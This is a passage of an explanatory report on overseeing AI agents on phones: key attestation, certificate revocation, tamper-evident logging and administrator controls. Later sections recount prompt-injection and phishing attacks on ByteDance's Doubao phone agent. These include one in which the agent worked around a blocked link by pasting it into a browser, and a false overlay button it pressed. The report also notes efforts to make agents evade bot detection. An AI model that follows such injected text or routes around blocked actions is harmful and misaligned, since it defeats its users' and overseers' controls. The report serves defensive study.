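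Apple leaves the serial number and hardware identifier out of the attestation when an employee enrols a personal phone through User Enrollment, the mode that separates work data from private data. If the clerk enrols her own iPhone this way, the attestation can show her employer that a genuine iPhone is running a particular version of iOS, but the employer can't use those identifiers to tell which iPhone it is.

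According to Apple, an employer can request a fresh attestation from each phone only once every seven days. If it asks sooner, the phone returns a stored one. If an attestation fails, the employer gets no explanation, because one could come only from the phone, which may be compromised. A network fault and a hacked iPhone can therefore look the same. Apple suggests trusting a device less after a failure, and the employer might then block its access, investigate, or eventually wipe the phone and revoke its certificates.

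Neither Android's key attestation nor Apple's two systems has a field for whether an agent is operating the phone.

### What a valid signature proves

Attestation happens once, or occasionally. The service then relies on the signatures the key produces, which App Attest calls assertions. For each sensitive request, the server sends a new challenge and the app adds it to the request. The phone calculates

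N = H(A ‖ H(R))

and signs N with the private key. R is the request, including the challenge, the supplier's account number and the amount. H is the SHA-256 hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. A contains a hash of the app's identifier and a counter that goes up with every signature.

The server recalculates N from the request it received and checks the signature against the public key it stored earlier. The check fails if somebody altered the request after the phone signed it. The server can also detect an old request that has been resent, because the challenge is wrong and the counter hasn't risen.

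A valid signature proves that the private key on this device signed exactly this data after the server issued the challenge. This rules out a copied key and a request altered in transit, but the clerk's employer would probably want it to prove more.

*Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes a system in which Android agents sign receipts with StrongBox keys. The paper states that key attestation does not prove an app's integrity, so attestation alone cannot confirm that a payments app is genuine and unmodified. It leaves combining attestation with Google's separate app-checking service to future work. Android does keep apps from using each other's keys, but Google describes that link between key and app as "only as secure as the operating system itself".

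Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes a related problem. A compromised phone can still pass attestation and then act as a broker, supplying valid attestations to modified apps on other phones without its key ever leaving the device. Apple gives app makers an approximate count of the keys a device has attested for their app in the past 30 days, since a broker would attest unusually many. Reinstalling an app also raises this count, so Apple advises app makers to investigate spikes and not to block people on the count alone. Newer Android certificate chains include a similar count of certificates issued to the phone.

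Whether a signature shows that the user agreed to a payment depends on the rules the app set when it created the key. Android lets an app require a fingerprint for every signature. An app can instead accept a passcode entered within a set number of seconds, but an agent could then obtain several signatures before the time ran out. A key with neither rule signs whenever the app requests a signature. Android also has a stricter option that limits the key to signing data the user has confirmed. The key's attestation shows which of these rules apply, so a payments service can refuse keys with weak rules.

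Google argues in its white paper that if the hardware lets only the legitimate user access a key, a signature also proves the user's authorisation. That seems right for showing an identity document, where the user knows what she is presenting, but it is too strong for a payment, because a clerk may touch the fingerprint sensor without reading the account number. Google acknowledges part of the problem in the same paper, writing that users need assurance that software cannot silently act for them.

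The signature also does not show that the agent understood its instructions, because the secure hardware has no information about why the app wanted a signature. Giving the agent its own key, with a mandate that limits it, would at least let the service tell the agent's requests from the clerk's.

### How an administrator issues a key

In the examples so far, the app created a key and one service stored the public half. An employer with thousands of phones and many services usually prefers certificates, because any service that trusts the employer's certificate authority can then recognise the phone's key.

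Websites use the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) protocol to obtain certificates without human involvement. An extension that is still a draft adds device attestation, an approach Apple has supported since iOS 16. One version of the draft (Weeks, Mallaya and Rajala, 2026) reached the final round of public comments in February. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues, 2026), a further revision, followed in August.

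The clerk's phone places an order for a certificate, giving its serial number. The certificate authority replies with a random token. The phone creates a key in secure hardware and returns an attestation that incorporates the token. The authority checks that the attestation comes from a source it trusts, that the attested key is the one in the certificate request, and that the attested serial number is the one in the order. If all three checks pass, it issues the certificate.

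The draft leaves certificate authorities to decide how to verify each kind of attestation. It also lets them accept other forms of proof from phones that can't attest. This is practical for a mixed fleet, but it means that a certificate alone may not show that its key is in hardware. Weeks and colleagues recommend leaving the phone's serial number out of the certificate unless a service needs it, because the owner can't change the number and anyone who saw it in several certificates could track the phone.

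A certificate for the phone is too broad if several apps can use it. Apple's *ManagedApp* describes a framework, available since iOS 18.4, that lets an administrator give one app its own passwords, certificates and identities (certificates with their private keys). Apple confirms that identities obtained through ACME can have hardware-bound, attested keys. An app and its extensions can receive different identities, so a VPN extension might have one that the main app can't use.

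Android lets an administrator do something similar through its interface for management software. The administrator can have the phone generate a key pair, then call `grantKeyPairToApp` to let a particular app sign with it and `revokeKeyPairFromApp` to withdraw that permission. Both calls arrived with Android 12. Android 16 added `grantKeyAccess` and `revokeKeyAccess`, which let an app share the use of its own key with another app and later stop sharing it. In each case, the app given access can request signatures but never receives the private key.

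The clerk's employer could therefore give a signing key to the payments app and none to the agent. The agent then couldn't sign payments directly, but if it opened the payments app and tapped "approve", the app would sign for it.

### Deleting a key, withdrawing a grant and revoking a certificate

An employer can take a key out of use by deleting it, withdrawing an app's permission to use it, or revoking the certificate that services rely on to trust it. These methods have different effects, particularly when the phone is offline.

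| Measure | Immediate effect | Does the phone have to receive an order? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the key | Nothing on the phone can sign with it | Yes | A certificate that nobody can use |
| Withdraw the grant | One app can no longer use it | Yes | The key, and any other app's access to it |
| Revoke the certificate | Services that check for revocation reject its signatures | No | A key that can still sign |

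For the clerk on the train, revoking the certificate is the best first step, but it works only if each service checks for revocation. A service that downloads the list of revoked certificates once a day could accept the agent's signatures until the next download. If the payments service stored the app's public key directly, as it would with App Attest, revoking an employer's certificate has no effect there, and the service has to remove the key from its own records.

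An employer can withdraw the grant to cut off one app and leave the others working. Deleting the key is more final, but it doesn't prevent a replacement. Apple tells app makers to expect new keys from existing users, because reinstalling an app or restoring a phone invalidates the old one. If an employer deletes a key but doesn't stop the certificate authority from issuing another, the app may be signing again the same day.

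Some organisations use a hardware-bound key to identify a phone to their management server. Restoring the phone deletes the key, so the phone drops out of management. If the organisation set the phone up for automatic enrolment, it then enrols again.

Revocation does not necessarily invalidate signatures that a service has already accepted. In the design by Baskaran and colleagues, receipts that the server verified before a revocation stay valid. A payments service could instead, for instance, hold large payments for a day so that a revocation could still stop them.

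Signing would be easier to stop if the key were kept on a server, because the server's operator could refuse each signature. Google's white paper objects to that arrangement on privacy grounds, because each use would also reveal its time, date and internet address to the server. A key on the phone can sign without a connection, so once an agent has access to it, the agent's use of it can be blocked only on the phone or by whoever receives the signature.

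### Leaked attestation keys

There is fairly good evidence that the chips prevent key extraction, though much of it comes from the companies that sell them. Apple describes the Enclave's protection against extraction as very strong. Android's compatibility rules require StrongBox hardware to hold a recognised security certification or to pass an accredited laboratory's evaluation against highly capable attackers. Those evaluations don't cover the attestation keys used to prove that a chip is genuine, and some of those keys have leaked on Android.

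Barnes and Willden (2019), in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, explained that manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a "batch" attestation key from Google during production. Sharing one key across a large batch of phones protects privacy, since a service can't use it to recognise an individual phone, but it makes a leak much worse. Anyone who obtains a batch key can sign certificates for keys that have never been in secure hardware, and the resulting chain leads correctly to Google's root. Revoking the batch key stops the forgeries but also makes legitimate phones in the batch fail attestation checks.

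Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, spotting the keys on social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from researchers. It usually revokes them within several days, but may take longer if it can securely give the affected phones new keys first. It also considers how many phones a revocation would affect. Forged attestations can therefore pass a correctly written check for some days, and a leak that affects a very common phone may take longer than most to fix. Google publishes the list of revoked certificates, but its policy gives no figures for leaked keys or affected phones.

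Android 12 introduced the longer-term remedy, Remote Key Provisioning. Google's servers issue attestation certificates to phones already in use, so the factory no longer has to install a shared secret. The certificates are short-lived and differ for each app, and Google can revoke those of a single phone. Google says the leaks affect only the older system.

Google's documents give different Android versions for when remote key provisioning became compulsory. *Key and ID attestation* gives Android 15, while the guide to verifying keys describes it as optional in Android 15 and as the only method for phones that launch with Android 16. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* predicted an even earlier change. Older phones with factory keys cannot switch, so for some years services will have to either accept those keys or turn away the phones' owners.

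Google also replaced the root certificate in 2026. Phones with remote provisioning began to receive certificates under the new root in February and were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Phones with factory keys keep using the old root. A payments service that had not added the new root by then would have rejected many of the newest and best-protected phones but still accepted older ones, whose keys are more likely to leak.

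Apple's servers issue its attestations, so phone manufacturers have no comparable batch key to lose. The brokering problem still affects Apple's system, because brokers use genuine attestations.

### How many phones have each level

Every iPhone since the 5s has a Secure Enclave, and those with an A11 chip or later, which Apple introduced in 2017, can use Managed Device Attestation. On Android, Google describes the TEE as globally available. StrongBox adoption is much less well documented. When Android 12 was recent, XDA Developers reported that Google strongly recommended StrongBox for new phones but did not require it, and that not many phones used it. That report is several years old and gives no percentage. Baskaran and colleagues designed their software to fall back to the TEE on phones without StrongBox.

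A service that required StrongBox would therefore turn away an unknown share of its Android customers. It can measure that share among its own users because every attestation records the security level. Weeks and colleagues suggest that employers do something similar by requesting attestation while still accepting other proof, counting how many phones can provide it, and only then making it compulsory.

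## Logs that show tampering, 1998 to 2026

A device-bound signature ties one payment to the clerk's phone. To find out why the agent made the payment, an investigator also needs to know what it did beforehand, such as opening the supplier's email and changing the account number. The phone can log those steps, but anyone who takes over the phone can try to rewrite the log.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, showed how to protect log entries written before a break-in. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. They assumed a machine that behaves properly until somebody breaks in and that contacts a trusted server only occasionally. With a constant, reliable connection, the machine could just send each entry to the server as it wrote it. Linking entries by their hashes was an older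 idea. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for agent records, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

### A new key for every entry

Applied to the clerk's phone, the method starts with a secret key, A₁, that the phone shares with the server. For each entry j, the phone calculates:

Kⱼ = H("Encryption Key" ‖ Wⱼ ‖ Aⱼ)

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ E(Kⱼ, Dⱼ) ‖ Wⱼ)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aⱼ)

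D is the entry's text and W is the entry's type, such as "payment". The first line derives an encryption key, K, and E(K, D) is the encrypted text. The second line links the entries into a chain, because each Y includes the previous one. In the third line, MAC stands for message authentication code, a check value that only somebody with the key can compute. The fourth line produces the key for the next entry, and the phone then erases the old key.

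Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who finds A₅ on the phone cannot work out A₄. This property is called forward security. The intruder can't read or forge the first four entries, but can write anything from the fifth onwards. Schneier and Kelsey accepted that no method could protect entries written after a break-in. They also noted that an intruder who arrives after the phone writes an entry but before it erases the key can still alter that entry.

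### Altering one entry and deleting another

Suppose the log on the clerk's phone has four entries:

1. Opened the supplier's email.
2. Changed the supplier's account number.
3. Opened the invoice for €4,200.
4. Approved the payment.

An intruder takes over the phone after the fourth entry and replaces the second with something harmless. A checker who recalculates Y₂ gets a different value from the one in the log, so the check fails at entry 2. If the intruder replaces Y₂ as well, the check fails at entry 3, because the phone calculated Y₃ from the old Y₂. But hashing needs no secret, so the intruder can also replace Y₃ and Y₄, and then the whole chain matches again.

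The authentication codes prevent this. The new Y₂ needs a new Z₂, and computing it requires A₂, which the phone has already erased. The server has A₁ and can derive A₂ from it, so it finds that Z₂ is wrong. Z₃ and Z₄ fail for the same reason.

If the intruder instead leaves the second entry alone and deletes the fourth, every remaining Y and Z is correct. No calculation on those three entries can distinguish the log from that of a phone whose agent opened the invoice and stopped there. If the server already holds Y₄, it can detect that the log it has received ends too early.

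Schneier and Kelsey's method gives some further protection, because the intruder can't continue the log from entry 3, or close it properly, without A₄, which is gone. The server therefore detects the deletion when the phone next has to add to the log or close it. It can't do so while the phone stays offline, and if the phone never comes back, the server can't determine whether entries were deleted or the battery died.

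### How much can vanish between two sendings

A phone therefore has to send its latest hash to another party regularly. If the clerk's phone does this every hour, an intruder can remove up to an hour of entries without causing a mismatch. Schneier and Kelsey called the interval a "knob" that the system's designer can turn, making it shorter where break-ins are more likely.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) estimate how batch size affects security and cost when logging an AI agent's actions. Their software groups the actions into batches and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain, where nobody can withdraw it. Assuming one action per second, batches of 10 leave 10 seconds of actions exposed to tampering, and batches of 1,000 leave about 17 minutes. For 100,000 actions on a low-fee blockchain, they projected costs of about $23 with batches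 of 10 and about 23 cents with batches of 1,000. On Ethereum itself, the projected costs were $68,850 and $689.

Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone detected the changes at every position except the last. The software detected all ten once it had committed each batch to a fixed set of hashes. The researchers acknowledge that, after a break-in, detecting that the end of the log has been cut off requires a copy stored elsewhere.

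The clerk's employer can keep the hashes on its own server, so it doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend public chains mainly for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a record keeper. The employer's harder problem is that phones often go offline. Somebody should investigate when a data-centre server misses its hourly hash, but a phone that misses one may be in a tunnel. The period in which its log could be altered without detection grows until it reconnects.

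A hash also can't restore a missing entry. If the server holds Y₄ and the phone has lost the fourth entry, the employer knows that something happened after the agent opened the invoice, but not what. The employer can recover the entry only if the phone sent it to the server before losing it.

### Merkle trees

Checking one old entry in a hash chain means going through all the later ones. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that this could take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events. The paper's prototype, which used a Merkle tree, needed a proof of only 3 KB. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

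For the clerk's four entries, let h₁ to h₄ be the hashes of the entries. The root is

R₄ = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the phone sends the entry, h₁ and H(h₃ ‖ h₄). The checker hashes the entry to get h₂, combines it with h₁, combines the result with H(h₃ ‖ h₄), and compares the outcome with R₄. This is an inclusion proof. It takes two hashes here, and doubling the log adds one more. A million entries need 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and with SHA-256's 32-byte hashes the proof is 640 bytes.

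A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the employer received the root when the log had two entries, R₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The phone now sends R₄ and one hash, H(h₃ ‖ h₄). The employer combines R₂ with that hash and should get R₄. If somebody had altered the second entry since then, the phone could not find a hash that combines with R₂ to give R₄. The employer can run this check without seeing any of the entries.

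Crosby and Wallach designed the tree for a log keeper that is never trusted, whereas Schneier and Kelsey trusted the machine until the break-in. The keeper signs each new root. Those who submit entries pass the signed roots to auditors, who compare them and demand proofs, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Without this exchange, the keeper could show one valid history to the employer and a different one to the bank. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested such forks, comparison with the published hashes detected all of them, while the chain and the tree detected none.

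Certificate Transparency, a 2013 standard, applied the idea to the certificates that identify websites. Public logs list the certificates, so an authority that issues a false one risks discovery. Its trees are nearly the same as Crosby and Wallach's, differing only in how they treat partly filled trees, according to a comment in an implementation by the Nordic research network NORDUnet (2014). Phones now routinely rely on these logs. According to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026), apps built for Android 17 expect, by default, a website's certificate to come with signed timestamps from public logs, though certificates from an employer's own private authority are usually exempt.

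### What an employer can log on Android

Android has offered administrators security logging since version 7.0. The employer's management app turns it on and collects the events in batches. Android Developers' *SecurityLog* lists what the phone records, including when an app starts, when somebody installs or removes one, when the phone locks and unlocks, and when a computer sends it commands over a cable. The phone also records when logging starts and stops, and when the log's storage is 90% full.

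This list has large gaps for the clerk's case. It includes the creation and deletion of cryptographic keys but not their use, so a signed payment leaves no entry. It also omits taps and agent sessions. The employer could see that the payments app started at 8:16, with a hash identifying the app file, but not whether the clerk or the agent operated it. If the phone had locked at 8:14 and stayed locked, that would suggest the clerk wasn't tapping.

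A second facility, network logging, records which app looked up or connected to which address. Each event's number is at least one higher than the last, so a missing number can reveal a gap, but the count resets when the phone restarts. The Android Developers documentation also lists traffic that the log misses, including traffic from apps that bypass Android's standard network libraries and traffic sent by UDP, a protocol common in streaming and calls. The phone tells the user that network logging is on.

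An employer normally waits about two hours for a batch of security events, according to Grafov's note on a change to Android's code, *Introduce "adb shell dpm force-security-logs"*. Restarting the phone during that time may lose some of them. The e Foundation's copy of Android's source code includes a warning that logs from before a restart come from a region of memory that may be empty or corrupted, and that some phones don't support retrieving them.

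### Intrusion logging for the phone's owner

In May 2026 Google released a version for owners, called intrusion logging, as an option in Android's Advanced Protection mode. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google developed it with Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders, mainly for people targeted by spyware operators, such as journalists. Investigators had previously relied on debugging logs, which lasted hours rather than months, according to *Android Intrusion Logs* by Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot of the security firm iVerify.

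MVT's *Check Android Intrusion Logs* explains that the records come from the same Android interface that administrators use, but they need no management software. They cover app starts and installations, locking and unlocking, USB file transfers, changes to system certificates, and network connections. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) says that the phone uploads them once a day by default. If somebody seizes or wipes the phone before an upload, up to a day of records could be lost.

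The phone encrypts the records before uploading them to Google's servers. The owner's Google password and screen lock protect the keys, so Google can't read the records. Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection* says that neither the company nor the owner can manually delete the records for 12 months. Turning the feature off stops the recording, but the phone first uploads whatever it has already collected. The owner can download the records on any Android device signed in to the same account, so they should survive a wipe of the phone. The phone may write events less often during very heavy activity.

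This arrangement relies on storage that the intruder cannot reach. The owner still has to trust Google to keep every record it receives, because she has no published root to check them against.

| | Employer's security log | Employer's network log | Intrusion logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | Employer | Employer | Owner |
| Who can read it | Employer | Employer | Owner, and anyone she gives it to |
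| How it leaves the phone | Batches, normally after about two hours | Batches of up to 1,200 events | Encrypted upload, once a day by default |
| What it covers on a company phone with a work profile | App starts in the work profile only, plus some events for the whole phone | Work profile only | The owner's device and network activity |

On 1 December 2026, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) announced that organisations could turn on Advanced Protection by policy on managed Android 17 phones that receive the December update. At the same time, Google moved intrusion logging into a separate group of "expert features", which it left out of enterprise support for now. Employers can therefore impose the mode's other protections but still have to use the older administrator logs. The same release lets users pause Advanced Protection for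 three hours (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout*).

### Aegon's signed receipts

Aegon, the design by Baskaran and colleagues, records something the agent did, whereas Android's own logs record apps and connections. Its narrow purpose is to give publishers evidence that an AI agent reading articles on their websites had a licence, and to show what the agent was permitted to do with the text. A company called the broker sells the licences and keeps the records.

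On a phone, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The phone creates a signing key in secure hardware and registers it with the broker, with an attestation.
2. The agent obtains a licence for an article, which the broker enters in its ledger under a transaction number.
3. The agent fetches the article. The publisher checks the licence without contacting the broker and reports a hash of the text it delivered.
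4. The phone writes a receipt with the transaction number, the time, a hash of the article and the licence terms, and signs it.
5. If the phone is offline, it keeps the receipt in an encrypted queue. It later sends receipts in batches of up to 100, waiting between one second and one minute before retrying a failed attempt.

The broker then verifies the attestation chain up to Google's root, checks the type of secure hardware, and rejects phones with an unlocked bootloader. It also checks the receipt's signature and confirms that the transaction exists, that the phone's hash of the article matches the publisher's, and that the receipt isn't a duplicate.

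The broker keeps its licensing transactions in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root, so outside auditors can ask for an inclusion proof. Publishers might misreport what they delivered, so by default the broker fetches 5% of the articles itself and compares the hashes. This check works poorly for pages that change often.

A payments company could use similar receipts for the clerk's agent, with the invoice in place of the article. The matching hashes are the most useful part because two parties with different interests must report the same thing. An intruder who controlled the phone could sign a false receipt, but it would not match the publisher's record.

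The design has serious limits, most of which Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge. Everybody has to trust the broker, which issues the licences, holds the signing key and maintains the ledger. Auditors can detect changes made to the ledger after the broker publishes a root, but a compromised broker could enter false transactions to begin with. An agent can also leave out events. Receipts don't include a hash of the previous receipt, so if one is deleted from the offline queue, the remaining receipts don't show that it is missing. The broker could notice a licence with no receipt, but it couldn't detect an omitted event if the agent had never requested a licence.

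The time limit can also hurt honest users. The broker rejects receipts more than seven days old, so a phone that spends two weeks offline loses part of its record.

Aegon is also a reference architecture with no measured results. Baskaran and colleagues plan to test signing speed on two Pixel phones, along with battery use and the offline queue. They give only targets, such as having StrongBox produce 95% of signatures in under 100 milliseconds and keeping receipts smaller than 4 KB.

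### What logging costs

Researchers have measured other recent systems, though not on phones. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action on an Apple computer. At that rate, 1,000 actions a day would take about a twentieth of a second of processing and half a megabyte of storage. Closing a batch took longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to sign the hash for the blockchain.

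*AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library for AI-assisted work, reports that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list in memory, but the library still handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured about 174 microseconds per request for a system that checks agents' identities and permissions and keeps a signed, hash-chained log. Their test simulated eight organisations in software. *Mandato* (2026), which combines signed mandates with chained logs, has so far published only an evaluation plan.

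Hashing is very unlikely to slow down an agent that waits much longer for its model to answer. Signing in secure hardware could add more delay. If each signature takes about 100 milliseconds, Aegon's target, an agent that performs 1,000 actions a day would spend about 100 seconds a day signing each one, or about one second signing one root per 100 actions. The second option leaves up to 100 actions unsigned at a time. Nobody has yet published how much battery either option uses.

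### Actions that never reach the log

All of these methods protect only recorded entries. If the agent approves a payment that is never logged, the chain stays intact and every proof still succeeds.

The distinction matters for the clerk because forward security protects only entries from before the break-in, and the hidden text in the supplier's email redirects the agent before it does anything wrong. If the agent writes its own log, the last reliable entry is probably the one about opening the email. The four-entry example works only if separate software that the email can't influence writes the entries.

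*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into agents' records. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The sample is small, but the result is what the mathematics would predict. The paper also gives a short proof that no signature or hash over the entries an operator submits can show that the operator submitted all of them.

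The missing evidence has to come from a company or system that observes the agent's actions separately. The payments company has its own list of approvals, which an employer can compare with the phone's log. Android would be another good place to record actions, since it passes the agent's taps to the apps in Google's Android Computer Control. For actions that stay on the phone, such as deleting stored mail, the operating system may be the only independent source of evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose routing all of an agent's actions through a checkpoint that runs code attested by secure hardware, but they leave this to future work.

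### Detail and privacy on a personal phone

An investigator would want the log to contain everything the agent read. On a personal phone, such a log would record much of the owner's private life. Even intrusion logging, which stores no messages, records the names of websites visited in Chrome's Incognito mode, though not the specific pages. The owner can't delete the records early, even by closing her account. Google warns that the law in some places may require her to hand over decrypted logs or her passwords. Once she downloads the logs, they are stored unencrypted in an ordinary folder, where an agent with access to her files might read them.

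As a compromise, the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues records hashes of the documents the agent consulted, along with the action it proposed, any human approval and the result, but not the model's reasoning. The clerk's log could show that the agent had read a particular email before it changed the account number. An investigator could hash the copy on the mail server and confirm that it was the same email, including its hidden text. This would not prove that the email caused the change, but it would be much stronger evidence than the payment record alone. Hashing hides the contents of a long email well, but anybody can discover an amount or a phone number by hashing every plausible value and looking for a match, unless the software mixes in a secret random value first.

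Each log entry's contents can be encrypted with a different key. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand then gets three keys and can read only those entries. Schneier and Kelsey's method allowed this in 1998, since each encryption key depends on the entry's type and the server decides which keys to release. The clerk's employer could read the payment entries but not those about her private mail. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this restriction depends on cooperation. Each batch has a master key, and a court that obtains it can unlock the whole batch.

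Information can also be removed from a log by destroying the encrypted contents or their keys. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine. It erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. The log still shows when the agent asked to do something and whether the system allowed it. That may be harmless on a work phone, but on a personal phone, the times when an agent opened a dating app or a clinic's booking page can be revealing even without the contents. A log for personal use would therefore have to leave out some apps altogether, and an investigator would have no record of what the agent did in them.

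## Phone agents arrive and device managers get switches for them, 2025 to 2026

Employers can decide beforehand whether agents may operate a phone at all, even if they can't fully reconstruct afterwards what an agent did on it. Few had reason to think about this before December 2025, when ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, launched a phone with a built-in agent that could operate other companies' apps. By late 2026, Google, Apple and Microsoft had all published settings that let administrators restrict agents. Most of these settings block only one of the ways an agent can operate a phone.

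### Three ways to operate other apps

Android's accessibility services help people who can't use a touchscreen in the usual way. One service reads the buttons on the screen aloud, and another presses them for the user. An agent with the same permission can read and press the buttons itself. It can be an ordinary app from a store, as long as the owner turns the permission on in the phone's settings. Ying and colleagues' agent works this way. Some research prototypes instead use Android's debugging interface, which lets a computer send taps to the phone.

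An agent can also call functions in an app, but only those the app's maker has written for this purpose. A payments company might offer one function that lists unpaid invoices and another that approves a payment. The agent supplies the invoice number and gets a result back without looking at the screen. Android's system for this is AppFunctions, and Apple's is App Intents.

The remaining route is screen automation run by the system itself. *ActReal* (2026) describes agents that come preinstalled or as privileged parts of the operating system, with permissions to capture the screen, launch apps and inject taps directly. Phone makers grant these permissions, and apps from a store can't get them. Google's Android Computer Control uses this route, but limits each session to apps the user has approved.

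| Route | What the agent needs | Does the app's maker take part? | Android setting that restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility service | The owner's permission | No | List of permitted accessibility services |
| App functions | Functions written by the app's maker | Yes | App functions policy |
| System-run screen automation | Privileges from the phone's maker | No | Nearby app streaming policy, for Google's framework in Android 17 |

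One agent can have several ways to operate apps. Google announced AppFunctions and Gemini's screen automation together, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Android expands agentic AI tools with AppFunctions and On-Device Automation Framework*. The screen automation began as a beta on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones, and it covered food delivery, groceries and taxi rides in the United States and South Korea. ByteDance had earlier launched its own phone agent with far fewer restrictions.

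### The Doubao phone

ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE launched the Nubia M153 phone on 1 December 2025 with ByteDance's Doubao assistant preinstalled. The limited run, priced at 3,499 yuan (about $500), sold out at once. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) described an official video in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant. Besides ByteDance's own apps, the assistant could operate the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the travel app Trip.com, and the review and lifestyle apps Dianping and Xiaohongshu.

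The assistant relied on an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software send touches to any app. A model analyzed the screen and selected where to tap, and the phone produced the tap. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) gives the example of an owner who asks the phone to open the messaging app WeChat and tell his wife he'll be home in 20 minutes. WeChat's maker, Tencent, did not have to build anything for this to work and had not agreed to it.

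Within three days, users reported that when the assistant tried to run WeChat, the app showed an error message about an abnormal login environment and logged them out. Li, Lv and Zheng reported similar blocks by two major banking apps, including the Agricultural Bank of China's, in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (2025). Several Alibaba apps followed, including Taobao and the ticket seller Damai, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). Caixin also reported blocks by the payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings.

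It isn't clear how many of these blocks were deliberate. Tencent denied taking targeted action. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributed the warnings and logouts to security controls that the assistant triggered by imitating a human user. That is plausible, because banks and payment companies have spent years building software to detect automated taps, a common sign of malware.

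*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that phone operating systems have no standard way for an agent to prove its identity to an app, so the app can't determine whether a tap came from a person, an approved agent or malware. The app's maker can either relax the checks, which also lets malware in, or block the agent completely. WeChat went further and logged the owner out along with the agent.

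ByteDance disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and then restricted it in financial apps, games and apps that pay users rewards, citing security and fairness. The first batch of phones had already sold out, so the company was removing features from phones people had bought. This is the clearest case so far of a company using a kill switch on its own phone agent, though it was responding to pressure from app companies rather than a fault in the agent.

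Large apps also had a commercial reason to block agents, because many of them make money from advertisements and recommendations, which an agent ordering dinner doesn't look at. Tencent had defended WeChat in the same way in 2017, when it reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations. A block by a large app is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous an agent is. Phone makers had commercial reasons for caution too. Most of those that ByteDance approached refused to give it deep access to their systems, according to Caixin, and many preferred to build their own assistants. Lawfare described a fierce debate in China over the security and privacy risks of such broad permissions.

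App makers also can't count on detecting agents for long. *Turing Test on Screen* is a benchmark for making phone agents behave more like humans, and *ActReal* examines how agents built into the system make automation harder to detect. If an app looks for taps that are too regular, an agent's maker can make them irregular. Detection would then catch the agents whose makers had not tried to hide them, and those are probably not the most dangerous.

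ByteDance may have drawn a similar conclusion. Cohen (2026), in *The First AI Agent Phone Isn’t Coming from Cupertino. It’s Doubao-Powered*, reported that a second Doubao phone, due on 16 September, would use standard protocols to request access from apps. This is weak evidence of what ByteDance eventually sold, because the article appeared nine days before the planned launch, on a site whose bylines look machine-written. If the account is right, the phone moves from the third route towards the second, and app companies decide what the agent may do.

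### Attacks on Doubao, and a redesign

Zou and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing tested the Doubao assistant without access to its code. They chose it because it was capable and closely integrated with the phone, and said it was not uniquely insecure.

One test used counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail. When the user asked for the real app, the assistant opened the fake. It recognised apps by their icons, visible names and package names, all of which an attacker can imitate, and did not check who had signed the apps. The signing certificates in Google's list for Gemini should prevent this particular mistake.

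In another test, the user asked the assistant to check a recent email that contained a phishing link labelled "Open in Sheets". The assistant tapped the link and, when it failed to open inside the mail app, copied the address and entered it in a browser without warning the user. For kill switch design, the workaround is more worrying than the tap, because an agent trained to finish its task may look for another way to do a blocked action. Blocking a single route may therefore not stop it.

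The third test used a malicious app with accessibility and overlay permissions, which let it read the screen and draw over other apps. When the assistant opened Gmail on the virtual display where it worked, the app drew a false message there that reported a slow network and offered a "Refresh" button. The assistant pressed the button. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker could attach a hidden action to such a button, such as confirming a subscription. The message never appeared on the phone's main screen, so an owner watching that screen would have seen nothing odd.

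These demonstrations on one product don't show how often such attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Zou and colleagues then measured rates with MobileSafetyBench, an existing set of harmless and high-risk phone tasks. They compared Doubao with Aura, their own design for an agent operating system.

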